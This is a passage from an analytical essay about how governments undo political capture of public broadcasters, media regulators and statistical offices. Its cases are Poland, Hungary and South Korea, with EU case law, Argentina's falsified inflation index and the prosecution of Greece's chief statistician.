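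Thirteen press-freedom and journalists' organisations, led by partners of the Council of Europe's safety platform, visited Budapest from 4 to 6 November and met the ministry, the new board and the Media Council. *Elégedett a kezdeti médiareformokkal a magyar helyzetet vizsgáló nemzetközi delegáció* (Molnár, 2026) reports that they found significant steps towards dismantling captured institutions and creating the conditions for independent public media. They would consider the reform a real success only if a second wave of laws dealt with the remaining problems and added safeguards against political interference. They also complained that data protection law still lacked an exemption for journalism, and that the government had not published the record of politically motivated surveillance since 2010 that the interior minister had promised in May.

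### South Korea: replacing the head after each election

In South Korea, replacing the public broadcasters' management became routine. The state owns the Korean Broadcasting System (KBS), and a public foundation owns most of MBC, the other large public broadcaster. Until 2025, KBS had eleven directors and MBC's foundation had nine. By custom rather than law, the president's side chose seven at KBS and six at the foundation, and the opposition chose the rest. Each board then picked its broadcaster's chief.

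Fixed terms did not protect the heads of South Korea's public broadcasters for long, because a new government could first change the board. In August 2023, under the conservative president Yoon Suk-yeol, the authorities removed the chairman of KBS's board, which shifted its majority. In September the new majority voted to dismiss KBS's chief, Kim Eui-chul, and Yoon approved the dismissal the same day. The liberal government of Moon Jae-in had removed the heads of KBS and MBC in a similar way in 2017 and 2018, after journalists at both broadcasters went on strike against them. The conservative president Lee Myung-bak had dismissed a KBS chief in 2008.

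The courts reviewed these dismissals slowly. The Supreme Court found in 2012 that Lee Myung-bak's dismissal of the KBS chief had been unlawful, and in 2023 it upheld a similar ruling on Moon's dismissal of a later KBS chief. In both cases, a successor had long since taken over. The courts acted faster at MBC. In July 2024 Yoon's media regulator, with only two of its five commissioners in office, named six new directors of MBC's foundation on a single day. A Seoul court suspended the appointments within a month, and MBC kept its management.

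South Korea's Democratic Party changed its mind about reform when it moved from opposition to government. In opposition in 2016, it proposed requiring a special majority of the board to appoint a broadcaster's chief, which would have forced the two camps to agree on a candidate. In 2017, a few months after taking office, Moon said he worried that such a rule would produce people without convictions, and his party let the bill drop. The party took up reform again after losing power in 2022, and Yoon vetoed the bills twice. After Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party won the presidency in June 2025, parliament passed three broadcasting laws in August.

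The laws enlarge the KBS board to fifteen directors and the board of MBC's foundation to thirteen, and they cap the share nominated by parties in parliament at 40%. At KBS the parties nominate six directors, the staff three, and the viewers' committee, academic societies and lawyers' associations two each. A panel of at least 100 citizens proposes candidates for chief. The board then chooses one by a three-fifths vote, which is nine votes at KBS, with a run-off if nobody reaches that. If the governing party had four of the six party seats and the opposition's two directors voted against its candidate, it would still need the votes of five directors whom no party had nominated. The laws also require the staff's consent to the appointment of the head of news.

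The conservative opposition called this a takeover by the unions, since the staff and many of the professional groups lean towards the Democratic Party. The objection has some force, because taking nominations away from politicians makes a board independent only if the groups that receive them are independent too, and a party can court a lawyers' association. To control the board, though, a party would have to win over several such groups at once, and a government cannot change their members by winning an election.

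Like Hungary's law, these are ordinary statutes that a later majority can copy or repeal. They ended the existing boards' mandates by requiring new boards within three months. The KBS deadline passed in November 2025 without a new board because the government was replacing the regulator that had to write the detailed rules.

### What the broadcasters put on air

New people and new rules matter because they affect the programmes. For Poland, the obvious baseline is the parliamentary election of October 2023, the last under PiS. Observers from the OSCE's election office, cited by Horonziak, found that TVP's coverage often distorted events to promote the ruling party and its policies. They also found that the main opposition party got far more airtime than the government on the two biggest channels, but that most of this coverage was sharply negative, while the government's was overwhelmingly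 positive.

Judged only by minutes of airtime, TVP favoured the opposition in 2023. The governing party now gets a large share, so the same measure would make the new TVP look more biased than the old one, which few people outside PiS seriously believe.

CMPF finds that TVP's performance has improved since 2023 and that the public has welcomed the changes, but that experts and international organisations, including the OSCE, still see too little impartiality, especially in political and election coverage. Wójcik, in Verfassungsblog, reports that the sixteen regional stations, some of which had run smear campaigns against opposition politicians, are now rated fairly well. In Wrocław, however, employees accused the station's managers of censoring material about the city's mayor. PiS politicians boycotted the new TVP at first but returned to its studios before the European elections of June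 2024. They probably would not have returned if it had treated them as the old TVP treated its opponents.

KRRiT has its own complaints about conduct, some of them specific enough to check. The defence ministry paid TVP nearly 900,000 zlotys to produce and broadcast the Armed Forces Day celebrations, which KRRiT considers a basic duty that taxpayers already fund. KRRiT also wants an inquiry into TVP's role in organising a presidential debate in the town of Końskie during the 2025 campaign, and into whether the campaign of Rafał Trzaskowski, the governing party's candidate, paid for it. PiS appointed KRRiT's leaders, so these charges need outside confirmation. Helping one candidate stage a debate would be a serious failure of the conduct test, but the electoral commission had not settled the matter by July 2026.

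Audience figures are weak evidence of whether TVP's new bulletins are fair. In July 2025 its main channel, TVP1, had 6.80% of viewing, 21% less than a year earlier, and fell just behind the right-wing private channel TV Republika. Horonziak also reports a fall of more than 70% at TVP Info. Part of TVP1's loss is probably due to football, since TVP showed the European championship in the summer of 2024. The rest has several possible explanations, including that viewers who liked the old propaganda had another channel to watch.

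Hungary's public broadcaster, MRTV, deliberately kept its news off air for 44 days in July and August 2026. Poland's TVP had brought back its main evening news, under a new name, within two days of its takeover. CPJ asked the Hungarian government to guarantee continuity. The break gave MRTV's government-appointed interim managers time to prepare a different kind of bulletin. The new bulletin aired at 6 a.m. on 20 August, lasted 25 minutes and opened with the inauguration of President András Baka, an Orbán critic. The news site Telex judged it balanced, with opposition and critical voices, according to CEETV's *Hungarian public news back on air after media reforms* (2026), which carries an AFP report.

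One bulletin is very thin evidence. The broadcaster said nobody from the old news programmes had edited it, while several employees told AFP that the staff remained largely the same. I would not make too much of that dispute.

 Reporters who followed orders under the old editors may work quite differently under new ones.

An episode from earlier that month is more troubling. The interim managers named a new head of news who had previously worked for media and companies owned by Orbán's inner circle. Many people objected, including Prime Minister Magyar, and the broadcaster withdrew the appointment the next day. The objection was reasonable, but because the prime minister had publicly criticised the choice, everyone in the newsroom could conclude that the next one had to please him. Critics complained of government interference. A stronger management would have kept its candidate or withdrawn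 the name for its own reasons.

South Korea offers something close to a controlled comparison, because Yoon got his way at KBS but not at MBC. On his first day in November 2023, the new KBS chief took a current-affairs programme off the schedule and replaced the main news anchor, and the next day he apologised for past bias. In February 2024 KBS broadcast a recorded interview with Yoon. The interviewer, Park Jang-beom, asked about a Dior handbag that Yoon's wife had accepted, which he called a small "pouch". Park became the head of KBS that December. MBC kept broadcasting reports that infuriated Yoon's office, which had barred MBC journalists from the presidential plane in 2022.

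This supports the view that control of the board changes the coverage, but it does not establish that MBC is independent. Critics say MBC prefers the Democratic Party, so its coverage of Lee Jae-myung's government is a better test of its independence than its coverage of Yoon's.

### Waiting for a lawful route

In December 2023 Poland's government could either leave the propaganda on air or bend the law to remove it. Stanley Bill, a professor of Polish studies at Cambridge, set out both sides within days in a commentary for the news site Notes from Poland (Bill 2023). The case for acting was that the coalition could not let party propagandists keep using huge sums of public money while openly breaching their legal duties. President Duda would probably have vetoed a new law, and PiS appointees filled both bodies that might have named new boards, so following the procedures might have meant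 waiting for years. Local and European elections were due in the spring.

Defenders can also argue from the 2016 ruling that, if PiS unconstitutionally took the power of appointment from KRRiT, the minister may not have been obliged to follow the procedure he ignored. That would explain why he could bypass the National Media Council, but not why he could also bypass KRRiT. Horonziak reports that constitutional lawyers doubted whether general company law could override the special rules for public broadcasting. The registry courts eventually accepted the liquidation, which settled who may sign for the companies but not the larger constitutional objection.

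Bill thought the takeover looked much like a continuation of PiS's own methods, and he worried that it could make those methods normal and would give PiS a rallying myth. He added that there was no direct symmetry, and that PiS's complaints about media freedom were staggeringly hypocritical. He also said the new public media might settle into a softer bias in favour of the new government, which is close to what observers have since described.

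The National Media Council had a majority friendly to the government by December 2024, so it could have replaced the boards about a year after Sienkiewicz did. Nobody could have relied on that in 2023, and the old TVP would have stayed in place through two elections. Still, the delay would have been much shorter than the indefinite wait that the coalition's supporters feared.

KRRiT's charge that the liquidation is a sham is hard to dispute on the facts. KRRiT says the companies are hiring staff, commissioning new productions and planning a new headquarters for a regional station, which companies that are winding up do not usually do. Wójcik, who is sympathetic to the reform, also writes that nobody intends to dissolve them. In April 2026 KRRiT's chair asked prosecutors to investigate whether the liquidators were only pretending to do their job, but by late July the prosecutors had not opened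 a case. KRRiT also complains that TVP denies its registered supervisory board access to the premises and documents. The ministry replies that a court case over the board's membership is still under way.

The government's best defense of liquidation is that it kept the broadcasters running after a veto cut off their money. That was a good reason in December 2023, but a much weaker one in 2026, when the ministry was paying them 1.2 billion zlotys in half a year. The threat of a veto does not excuse the delay in publishing a bill either, because a ministry can draft and publish one without the president. If Duda had vetoed it, voters would at least have known what the coalition wanted to replace the liquidators with, and who had stopped it.

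Hungary avoided the problem of legality because parliament changed the law before the government changed the managers. Orbán still called the suspension of the news a "despotic" move in July and told people to follow private media close to his own side, according to *Државни медији у Мађарској без информативног програма* (Јаковљевић, 2026). His advice weakens his complaint, because a despotic government would be unlikely to leave its opponents a large private media group.

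He still has a strong point that Fidesz also acted lawfully when it took over public media in 2010, with the same majority, the same kind of motion and the same speed. Legality alone cannot distinguish a restoration from a capture. A better question is what the new rules prevent the winners from doing. Hungary's new law limits the governing party to three of the nine nominees, whereas the old one let Fidesz fill every seat on the Media Council. But the new law also let the governing party reject the opposition's nominees, and so far it has used that power.

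Wójcik, writing about Hungary with Poland in mind, argues that measures which breach the law must stay exceptional and proportionate, and that a full legislative package should follow quickly. A government that takes emergency control of a broadcaster could make this easier to enforce by announcing at the start when its control will end and who will take over. A missed deadline would then be obvious. Hungary's interim managers had something similar. The government planned to have a chief executive by the end of October, and the board appointed one three weeks late. Poland's liquidators never had a deadline. If PiS wins the election due in 2027 before a new law passes, its culture minister will be able to replace them quickly and cite Sienkiewicz's actions as precedent.

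## Rebuilding media regulators and statistical offices

When Poland's culture minister dismissed the managers of public television in December 2023, he could at least cite company law, because the state owned the company. The media regulator, the National Broadcasting Council (KRRiT), has no owner. It is a constitutional body whose members serve six-year terms, and no minister can dismiss them or liquidate the council. The current members took office on 3 October 2022, a year before PiS lost its majority, and can stay until 3 October 2028.

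Fixed terms let regulators make decisions without worrying about what the people in power want. A regulator deciding whether to fine a television channel that has embarrassed the prime minister can apply the law if nobody can dismiss her until her term ends, whereas a fine is the safe choice if the prime minister can dismiss her next week. But a fixed term also protects a colleague whom an earlier government picked for his loyalty. A statute cannot easily tell the two apart, because letters of appointment don't list loyalty as a reason, and the government that most wants to distinguish them also stands to gain from how the distinction is drawn.

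### Poland: a council that outlasted its government

The Sejm chooses two of KRRiT's five members, the president chooses two, and the Senate, the upper house, chooses one. In 2022 PiS dominated the Sejm and President Andrzej Duda was its ally, so PiS and Duda filled four seats between them. The Senate, where today's governing parties already had a majority, chose the fifth member, Tadeusz Kowalski.

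Polish law does allow the whole council's term to be ended early. Every spring KRRiT submits a report on its work to both chambers and the president. If both chambers reject it and the president agrees, all the members lose their seats within 14 days. This has happened only once since the law took effect in 1993, according to Grzesiok-Horosz's *National Broadcasting Council submits annual report on its activities* (2026). Tusk's majority has rejected the report three years in a row. Duda refused to end the term in 2024, and his successor, Karol Nawrocki, refused in 2025 and again in September 2026 (Gondola, *A lengyel elnök védi az Országos Rádió- és Televíziótanácsot*, 2026).

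The procedure is badly designed. The chambers can reject a report for purely political reasons, without showing that any member broke the law. A regulator most needs protection when one party controls both chambers and the presidency, but such a party can dismiss the whole council in any year. When rival parties share those institutions, as they do now, the procedure protects every member, including those chosen for their politics.

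That left the coalition with the option of pursuing individuals, and it targeted Maciej Świrski, KRRiT's chair since 2022. Under him the council fined TVN, the country's largest private television network, 550,000 zlotys (€128,000) over a documentary about how Pope John Paul II had dealt with clerical abuse. It also fined Radio Zet for alleged disinformation, but a court overturned that fine in 2024. The coalition's eleven charges against Świrski included delaying licence decisions without good reason, imposing arbitrary fines and withholding money from public media after the change of government.

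On 25 July 2025 the Sejm voted 237 to 179, with 16 abstentions, to send Świrski before the State Tribunal, a court that can remove the highest officials from office for breaking the constitution or the law. The vote automatically suspended him. Notes from Poland (2025) reports that he called the charges politically motivated and refused to step aside. The tribunal had not tried anyone since 2005.

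Świrski also said that the vote itself was unconstitutional. Nine days earlier, in *A member of the National Council of Radio and Television Broadcasting* (2025), a five-judge panel of the Constitutional Tribunal had ruled that KRRiT members deserve the same protection as government ministers, whom the Sejm can indict only with three-fifths of its 460 members. That would take 276 votes, 39 more than the coalition had. But PiS had filled the Constitutional Tribunal too, and two of the five judges, Stanisław Piotrowicz and Krystyna Pawłowicz, had earlier sat in parliament for the party. One captured institution can protect another in this way. The coalition ignored the ruling and applied the existing statute, which requires only an absolute majority, meaning more than half of the members present.

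Świrski had a better argument in EU law. Article 30 of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive lets a state dismiss members of a media regulator only if they no longer meet conditions set in advance by national law, and it requires published reasons. Three days before the vote, Świrski complained in his *Petition to the European Parliament* (2025) that the Sejm could suspend a regulator by an ordinary political majority, for as long as a trial took, without a finding of guilt. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he has been right so far about the time. By July 2026, a year after the vote, the State Tribunal had not yet settled which judges would hear the case, according to Press.pl's *Wniosek o pociągnięcie Świrskiego do odpowiedzialności ugrzązł w Trybunale Stanu*.

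Świrski remains a member and is still entitled to his salary. His colleagues removed him as chair three days after the vote and elected Agnieszka Glapiak, whom the same PiS-dominated Sejm had chosen alongside him. The larger effect was on the council's ability to make decisions. Wirtualnemedia.pl's *Prezydent nie skróci kadencji KRRiT. Rada może pracować do jesieni 2028 roku* (2026) explains that the four remaining members have to be unanimous to pass a resolution, so any one of them can block a decision. That includes Kowalski, whom the other three could previously have outvoted with Świrski's help.

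Glapiak told a Sejm committee that an independent regulator has ["no obligation to please politicians"]. She is right, and KRRiT does not please this government. In 2025 it monitored TVP's news channels for three months and found that they fell short on impartiality, a complaint that OSCE observers have also made. But people chosen by PiS need little independence to criticise a government that PiS opposes. A better test would compare, case by case, how KRRiT treated TVN and private channels friendly to PiS over the same years.

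The government's draft media law would enlarge the council from five members to nine, with the Sejm choosing four, the president three and the Senate two. Candidates would need the support of media or cultural organisations, would face public hearings, and could not have belonged to a political party in the previous five years. One third of the members would be replaced every two years. In its opinion *Poland* (2026), Media Freedom Rapid Response (MFRR), a consortium of press-freedom groups, welcomes the changes as "safeguards but not firewalls".

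The numbers support that description. Two rounds of replacement would come up in a four-year parliament, covering six of the nine seats. A party that held both chambers and the presidency would fill only three seats in the first round, so it would have to wait for the second, two to four years into that parliament, to get a majority. Enlargement would not help the present coalition much either. If the current members stayed and the Sejm, the Senate and the president filled the four new seats, the coalition's chambers would choose three newcomers to join Kowalski and Nawrocki would choose one to join the three active PiS-era members, leaving the council split four to four.

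The bill would also give the council new powers, including choosing supervisory boards for public media, overseeing state advertising and giving opinions on media mergers. MFRR's members want parliament to reform the council first, because otherwise its current members would get these powers.

Reformers can also lose control of a media body when its members' terms end. Under Poland's current law, the National Media Council appoints the managers of public media. Press.pl's *Senat przyjął sprawozdanie Rady Mediów Narodowych, ale koalicja straci w niej większość* reports that the coalition has a majority on the council only until December 2026, when the term of a member recommended by the Left, one of its parties, ends. After that, ending TVP's liquidation without a new law would let a body the government does not control choose the managers, which gives the government one more reason to leave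 the liquidators in place.

### Hungary: ending every term at once

Péter Magyar had a two-thirds majority and did not have to negotiate with anybody. Since 2021, András Koltay had been president of both the media and communications authority, NMHH, and its Media Council, through which Fidesz had steered licences and mergers. Both terms were meant to last nine years. The June 2026 law ended the terms of all Media Council members, including Koltay, on 27 June (Népszava, *Szombattól már nem hírhamisító Papp Dániel vezeti a közmédiát*, 2026). On 1 July Magyar announced on Facebook that Koltay was also losing the NMHH presidency. Hungary's president, Tamás Sulyok, signed the dismissal while Magyar was pressing him to leave office.

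On 22 September parliament elected a new council. Gábor Polyák, a media lawyer and academic, became its president by 132 votes to 52. He will serve five years and the other members four, compared with nine-year terms on the old council. Shorter terms prevent a new government from facing a hostile regulator for most of a decade, but they also make recapture easier. The other members' terms expire in September 2030, a few months after the next regular election, so whoever wins can replace them almost at once.

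Tisza nominated candidates for three of the six open ordinary seats, and Fidesz, its ally KDNP and the far-right Mi Hazánk nominated one each. Tisza's candidates won almost unanimously, Mi Hazánk's got 171 votes, and Fidesz's lost by 72 to 95. KDNP's lost by only 78 to 84 (InfoGyőr, 2026), which suggests that quite a few Tisza members were willing to have him. *Egy tagot választottak a Médiatanácsba* (Ancsy, 2026) reports that he lost a second vote on 13 October by 53 to 127. Fidesz and KDNP walked out both times.

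KDNP then nominated a former Hungarian Radio executive instead, and the responsible committee backed him unanimously. The committee rejected Fidesz's new candidate the same day. So the majority was still choosing among its opponents' candidates, but it was not excluding the whole opposition, contrary to what its first votes on the public media board had suggested.

One of the new rules did work quickly. Mi Hazánk's council member became a vice-president of his party at the end of September. Holding both posts was a conflict of interest, so he resigned from the council within about two weeks and parliament elected a replacement.

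Polyák is an unusual choice because he had already written down much of what the office ought to be doing, and his own authority can now be judged against that list. In November 2025, *Monitoring the implementation of the European Media Freedom Act* (Barki and Polyak, 2025) reviewed the tasks that the new EU regulation gives to national authorities. The regulator has to set criteria for judging media mergers, keep a public database of who owns which outlet, and report every year on state advertising. The paper found that Hungary had done none of this. It also concluded that NMHH should have examined Indamedia's purchase, a few weeks earlier, of *Blikk* and the rest of Ringier's Hungarian titles.

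As under Orbán, the prime minister proposed him as head of NMHH and the president of the republic signed the appointment. In *Kapuőrcsere*, an opinion piece for Népszava, Frank (2026) argued that the authority was never meant to carry out any government's media policy, and that replacing its head would be a turning point only if it were more than a change of political sides.

### What EU law says about clearing out a regulator

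The Court of Justice of the EU has already ruled against Hungary for something similar. András Jóri became the country's data protection commissioner in 2008 for a six-year term, but Orbán's government abolished his office at the end of 2011 and replaced it with a new authority under someone else. When the European Commission sued, Hungary argued that it had merely changed the institutional model.

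In April 2014, in case C-288/12, the Court accepted that a state may redesign its supervisory authorities. But it held that the state must let the person in office serve the full term, if necessary through transitional arrangements, unless existing rules provide grounds for removal. A reorganisation is not such a ground. The judges were concerned that if a government could end a term early by reorganising an authority, officials still in office might start anticipating its wishes, which the Court called "prior compliance". In 2016 it used much the same reasoning for two Spanish telecoms regulators who had lost their posts when the government merged several agencies.

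Jóri did not get his job back. The judgment came five months before his term would have ended anyway, and his successor stayed on.

The 2014 case concerned data protection law, which requires "complete independence". Media regulators have had their own guarantees since a 2018 amendment to Article 30 of the audiovisual directive, the provision Świrski relied on. Article 7 of the European Media Freedom Act extends those guarantees to the regulators' new tasks. On a plain reading, these rules are a problem for Magyar's government, because the June law ended every member's term by statute, without individual reasons or reference to conditions set in advance.

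Defenders of the law can answer that the Court wanted to keep officials from giving in to pressure, that Hungary's Media Council had given in long ago, and that protecting its members' terms would therefore preserve what the rule exists to prevent. This is a serious argument, but it has no clear limit, since Orbán's supporters could have said the same in 2010 about officials they regarded as left-wing. A law that named the decisions each member had to answer for, and let a court review the removal within a few months, would have been slower than the one parliament passed but much faster than Poland's State Tribunal. The government could also have paid the outgoing members for the rest of their terms, which would have cost little compared with the budget of public television.

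President András Baka, who signed Polyák's appointment, has personal experience of the issue. Orbán's parliament ended his term as head of Hungary's Supreme Court three and a half years early in a judicial reorganisation. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2016 that this had violated his right to a court and his freedom of expression.

### Abolishing the office, or splitting it

Ecuador abolished its media regulator, along with the post of its head, rather than rebuild it. Under President Rafael Correa, a 2013 law had created a superintendency of information and communication, known as Supercom, with the power to punish outlets for what they published. In early 2014 it fined the newspaper *El Universo* over a cartoon about a police raid and ordered the cartoonist, Bonil, to correct the drawing. Correa's successor, Lenín Moreno, fell out with him, and a 2019 reform closed Supercom.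 Closing it was sensible because its main job was to police content, and a democracy can manage without such an office. Abolition would not have worked in Poland or Hungary, where someone still has to assign radio frequencies and enforce advertising limits.

Splitting a regulator makes more sense when the trouble comes from combining jobs that conflict. The US Minerals Management Service leased offshore areas to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and also inspected their rigs for safety. In 2008 government investigators reported that employees of its royalty programme had accepted gifts from oil companies, and had taken drugs and had sex with oil company employees. The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing eleven workers, and within a month the interior secretary ordered the agency split into three, so that safety inspectors would no longer work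 in the same agency as the people raising revenue. Stigler had recommended changing what regulators get rewarded for, and the split was an attempt to do that. But Christopher Carrigan, one of the two critics of Stigler's truck study, argued in his 2014 essay *Captured by Disaster?* that the agency had largely done what Congress and successive presidents wanted, which was to increase domestic oil production. If he is right, the split did not address the main cause of the agency's failures.

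### Argentina: inflation that outsiders could check

Judging whether a media regulator has recovered takes years of reading its decisions, whereas outsiders can check a statistical office's published numbers against other evidence.

In January 2007 the government of Néstor Kirchner removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index at INDEC, Argentina's statistics institute. The commerce secretary, Guillermo Moreno, had been pushing her staff for the names of the shops that supplied prices, which the law kept secret to protect shopkeepers from pressure. Under her replacement, the official inflation rate fell below the price increases shoppers were seeing. The lower rate gave the government better headlines and also reduced what it owed, because a large share of its bonds paid interest and principal linked to the index.

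Alberto Cavallo, an Argentine doctoral student at Harvard, started collecting prices himself that year, using a program that visited large supermarkets' websites every day and recorded the price of each item. He calculated the average price change within each category, such as dairy products or drinks, and combined the categories using the official spending weights. He published the results on a website called Inflación Verdadera ("true inflation"). The program needed nobody's cooperation, so no government could find out which shops to pressure.

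In *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013), Cavallo compared four years of this data with official statistics. Online prices in Argentina rose by more than 20% a year on average, against about 8% in the official index. To check whether supermarket websites were a good guide to prices in general, he applied the same method to Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, where the results were close to the official figures. Over four years, the price of goods that cost 100 pesos would rise to 136 at 8% a year and to 207 at 20%.

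Private consultancies were also publishing estimates, and in 2011 Moreno began fining them 500,000 pesos each. Opposition members of Congress, who had parliamentary immunity, then collected the consultancies' figures and announced a monthly average, known as the Congress index.

| Year | Official inflation | Congress index |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 9.5% | 22.8% |
| 2012 | 10.8% | 25.6% |
| 2013 | 10.9% | 28.4% |
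| 2014 | 23.9% | 38.5% |

The false price index distorted other statistics that depended on it. INDEC counted people as poor if they could not afford a basket of goods, so understating the prices of those goods lowered the official poverty rate. It put the rate at 4.7% for the first half of 2013, while researchers at the Catholic University of Argentina found that more than a quarter of the population was poor. INDEC then stopped publishing the figure.

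On 1 February 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina for failing to correct its inflation and growth data. Argentina was the first member it had ever censured. A year later the government introduced a new national index, which explains the jump in the official figure for 2014. The new numbers looked believable for a month or two, but the table shows how much of the gap returned. Outside pressure had improved the method without changing who controlled the office.

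Mauricio Macri, who became president in December 2015, chose Jorge Todesca to run INDEC. Todesca's consultancy was one of those that Moreno had fined. In January 2016 the government declared a statistical emergency for the rest of the year, and INDEC suspended its price index and referred users to the indexes of the city of Buenos Aires and the province of San Luis. Bevacqua came back as technical director but left within weeks because she wanted more time to build a sound index than the government would allow.

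The new index, covering greater Buenos Aires, appeared in June 2016 and showed prices rising 4.2% in one month. In September INDEC published its first poverty rate in three years, 32.2%. The IMF lifted its censure on 9 November, and a national price index followed in mid-2017. INDEC's publications now carry a warning to treat data from January 2007 to December 2015 with reservations. Nobody can fully reconstruct the data for those years, because prices that weren't honestly recorded at the time are lost. Economists have to fill the gap with provincial indexes and Cavallo's data.

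The rebuilt office also showed its independence by reporting high inflation under both sides. It put inflation at 53.8% for 2019, the year Macri sought re-election and lost. The side that had captured INDEC then returned to power, with Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, president during most of the years of false figures, as vice-president. INDEC still reported 94.8% for 2022 and 211.4% for 2023, which badly damaged her government.

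Argentina's statistics office, INDEC, was rebuilt without the legal protection that most advice on statistical independence calls for. A 1968 law still places it under the executive, and its director has no protected term. This let Moreno take it over easily in 2007, but it also let Macri replace its management within weeks, while Poland's coalition has spent three years failing to change the broadcasting regulator, KRRiT. The memory of the first attempt and the certainty of being caught probably deterred later governments from trying again. Supermarket prices are easy to check, and a government that falsified them again would be embarrassed within a month.

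Choices of method are harder for outsiders to police, and one caused new trouble at INDEC in 2026. INDEC still weighted its index by what households had bought in 2004 and 2005. It had prepared a new version, based on a survey from 2017 and 2018, that gave more weight to housing, utilities and transport and less to food, and planned to start using it with the figure for January. President Javier Milei's government, which presented falling inflation as its main achievement, postponed the change. INDEC's director, Marco Lavagna, resigned on 2 February. The economy minister, Luis Caputo, said the change would come once disinflation was firmly established.

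This was much less serious than what happened in 2007. INDEC kept collecting actual prices, its technical director took over, and economists could apply the newer weights themselves to see the difference. Still, a statistical office should decide when to update its own index, and Caputo's explanation made the timing of the update depend on the index's results.

### Greece: the statistician in the dock

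Andreas Georgiou left the IMF in August 2010 to run Greece's new statistical authority, ELSTAT. The old office had sent the EU false or unreliable budget figures for years, and the discovery in late 2009 that the deficit was far larger than reported had helped set off the debt crisis. In November 2010 Georgiou put the 2009 deficit at 15.4% of GDP, up from an estimate of 13.6% in April. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, had repeatedly attached reservations to Greek data, but it accepted this figure without any.

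Critics, including a member of ELSTAT's own board, accused Andreas Georgiou, its president, of inflating the deficit to justify austerity. The timing does not fit the accusation well, because Greece had agreed to its first bailout in May 2010, three months before he took the job. Prosecutors nevertheless brought a criminal case against him in 2013, alleging €171 billion in damage to the state, and he faced a possible life sentence. Investigators and judges recommended dropping the case more than once, but higher judicial authorities revived it, and it ended only in 2019.

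In 2017 an appeals court gave Georgiou a suspended two-year sentence for sending the deficit figure to Eurostat without first letting the board of ELSTAT, the Greek statistical office, vote on it. He was trying to follow the European Statistics Code of Practice, which makes the head of a statistical office solely responsible for deciding on methods and releases. A former senior official also won a civil case over Georgiou's public defence of the revised figures, under a Greek rule that allows a person to sue even if the damaging statement is true. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had denied Georgiou a fair hearing, because its highest court had not explained why it refused to refer his questions about EU law to the EU's Court of Justice.

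Georgiou spent six years facing a possible life sentence over a deficit figure that Eurostat had accepted. He left office when his five-year term ended in 2015. Governments of the left and the right were in power while the cases went on, and none had much to gain from defending him, since his figure embarrassed the parties that had run up the deficit and undercut those that blamed foreign creditors for the cuts. By contrast, Świrski, who is accused of abusing his office, has so far only been suspended and is still entitled to his salary.

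## Undoing private ownership and state advertising

Hungary's new majority ended the old regulators' terms by law, and Poland's brought the chair of KRRiT before a special court, but neither majority can do much about who owns a newspaper. The businessmen who built Orbán's private media legally own what they bought, and the European Convention on Human Rights protects their property whichever party they supported. To take a newspaper from its owner, a government would have to prove a crime in court or compensate the owner.

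The owners are vulnerable because their outlets depend on state money. Some outlets in KESMA, the pro-Orbán media foundation, drew up to 80% of their revenue from the state. Suppose a county newspaper costs 95 a year to produce and earns 100, of which 75 comes from ministries and state companies. If the 75 stops, the owner keeps the newspaper, but it loses 70 a year. Szeidl and Szucs's work suggested that some owners who believe in the cause would bear such a loss. Events in Hungary since April 2026 have been showing how many do.

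### What happened to Orbán's outlets

Some owners made changes before the new government took office. TV2, Hungary's most popular television channel, dismissed its news director and dropped its main news programme within weeks of the election. Its owner, Miklós Vaszily, blamed the "erosion of its brand", according to Reuters' *Orban's media empire crumbles after Hungary election defeat* (2026). The news site Index removed its editor-in-chief after admitting that a document it had published as Péter Magyar's secret tax plan did not come from his party. Orbán soon described both as outlets that used to support him.

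Vaszily adapted without being expropriated, much as the FIAT newspapers in Italy did whenever the government changed. The changes at TV2 are therefore hard to count as restoration, since an owner who drops a propaganda bulletin because his side lost may be just as obliging to the winners. TV2's treatment of Magyar's ministers over the next few years will be better evidence of restoration than the cancelled programme.

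The outlets inside KESMA had less room to adapt. Gábor Polyák, who now heads the Media Council, told CJR in April that the conglomerate was on "death row" (*Hungary Got a Fresh Start. Will Its Media?*, 2026). He estimated that only about half a dozen right-wing outlets could break even in a competitive market.

Mediaworks, KESMA's publishing company, began dismissals on 15 June, and Népszava's *Ismét tömegesen bocsátanak el embereket a Mediaworkstől* (2026) put the expected total at 180 to 200 people. The company suspended the tabloid *Ripost* and *Metropol*, the free paper once owned by Lajos Simicska's business partner. Novinky's *V Maďarsku kolabují média, která podporovala Orbánovu vládu* (2026) reported that the news site PestiSrácok had dismissed its whole staff and the daily *Magyar Nemzet* had dismissed half of its staff. In late July, Népszava's *Folytatódik a Mediaworks leépítése,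 újabb 200 embert küldhetnek el* (2026) carried reports of another 200 job cuts.

The regional press shrank most. KESMA had owned every county daily in Hungary. By August, twelve of the eighteen that existed at the time of the election had become weeklies, three had gone online only, and three, all in the west, still appeared daily. *Magyar Nemzet* also became a weekly.

Documents that the news site 444.hu obtained after a request by Transparency International show part of what these outlets had lost. Between April and December 2025, Orbán's cabinet office spent at least 9 billion forints (about €22 million) on advertising in newspapers and news sites, 7.1 billion on television and 1.1 billion on radio. Népszava's *Több mint félmilliárd forintnyi állami hirdetéshez jutott fél év alatt az Origo* (2026) gives 557 million forints for Origo and 390 million for Mandiner. Német's *Az Origo fél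 év alatt félmilliárdot, a Pesti Srácok kétszázmilliót szakított* (2026) gives about 200 million for PestiSrácok and reports that the office also paid for its own experts to appear on talk shows and podcasts. The true totals are higher because the documents cover only some of one office's contracts.

Lost advertising is probably the main cause of the closures, but not the only one. Népszava's *Nem az volt a baj, amit megírtunk* (2026) summarises anonymous interviews that nearly twenty current and former employees of the county papers and their production centres gave to the news site 24.hu. They said the company had been running down its printed papers for years. Some resented the word "propagandist", and one said the problem was what the papers had left out rather than what they had printed.

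That remark describes fairly well what readers lost in the collapse. A county paper that ignored ministers' scandals still covered the hospital, the council budget and the local football team, and independent local reporting had almost disappeared under Orbán. Closing a captured newspaper ends the capture but does not give its readers an independent paper. A few titles may return. *Un mare cotidian din Ungaria, închis în mandatul lui Viktor Orban* (Ionescu, 2026) reports that *Népszabadság*, the left-liberal daily that closed in 2016, reappeared on 8 October 2026 as a news site and a weekly magazine. But the revived paper serves a national readership, and a small county is a much harder market.

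### The promised moratorium

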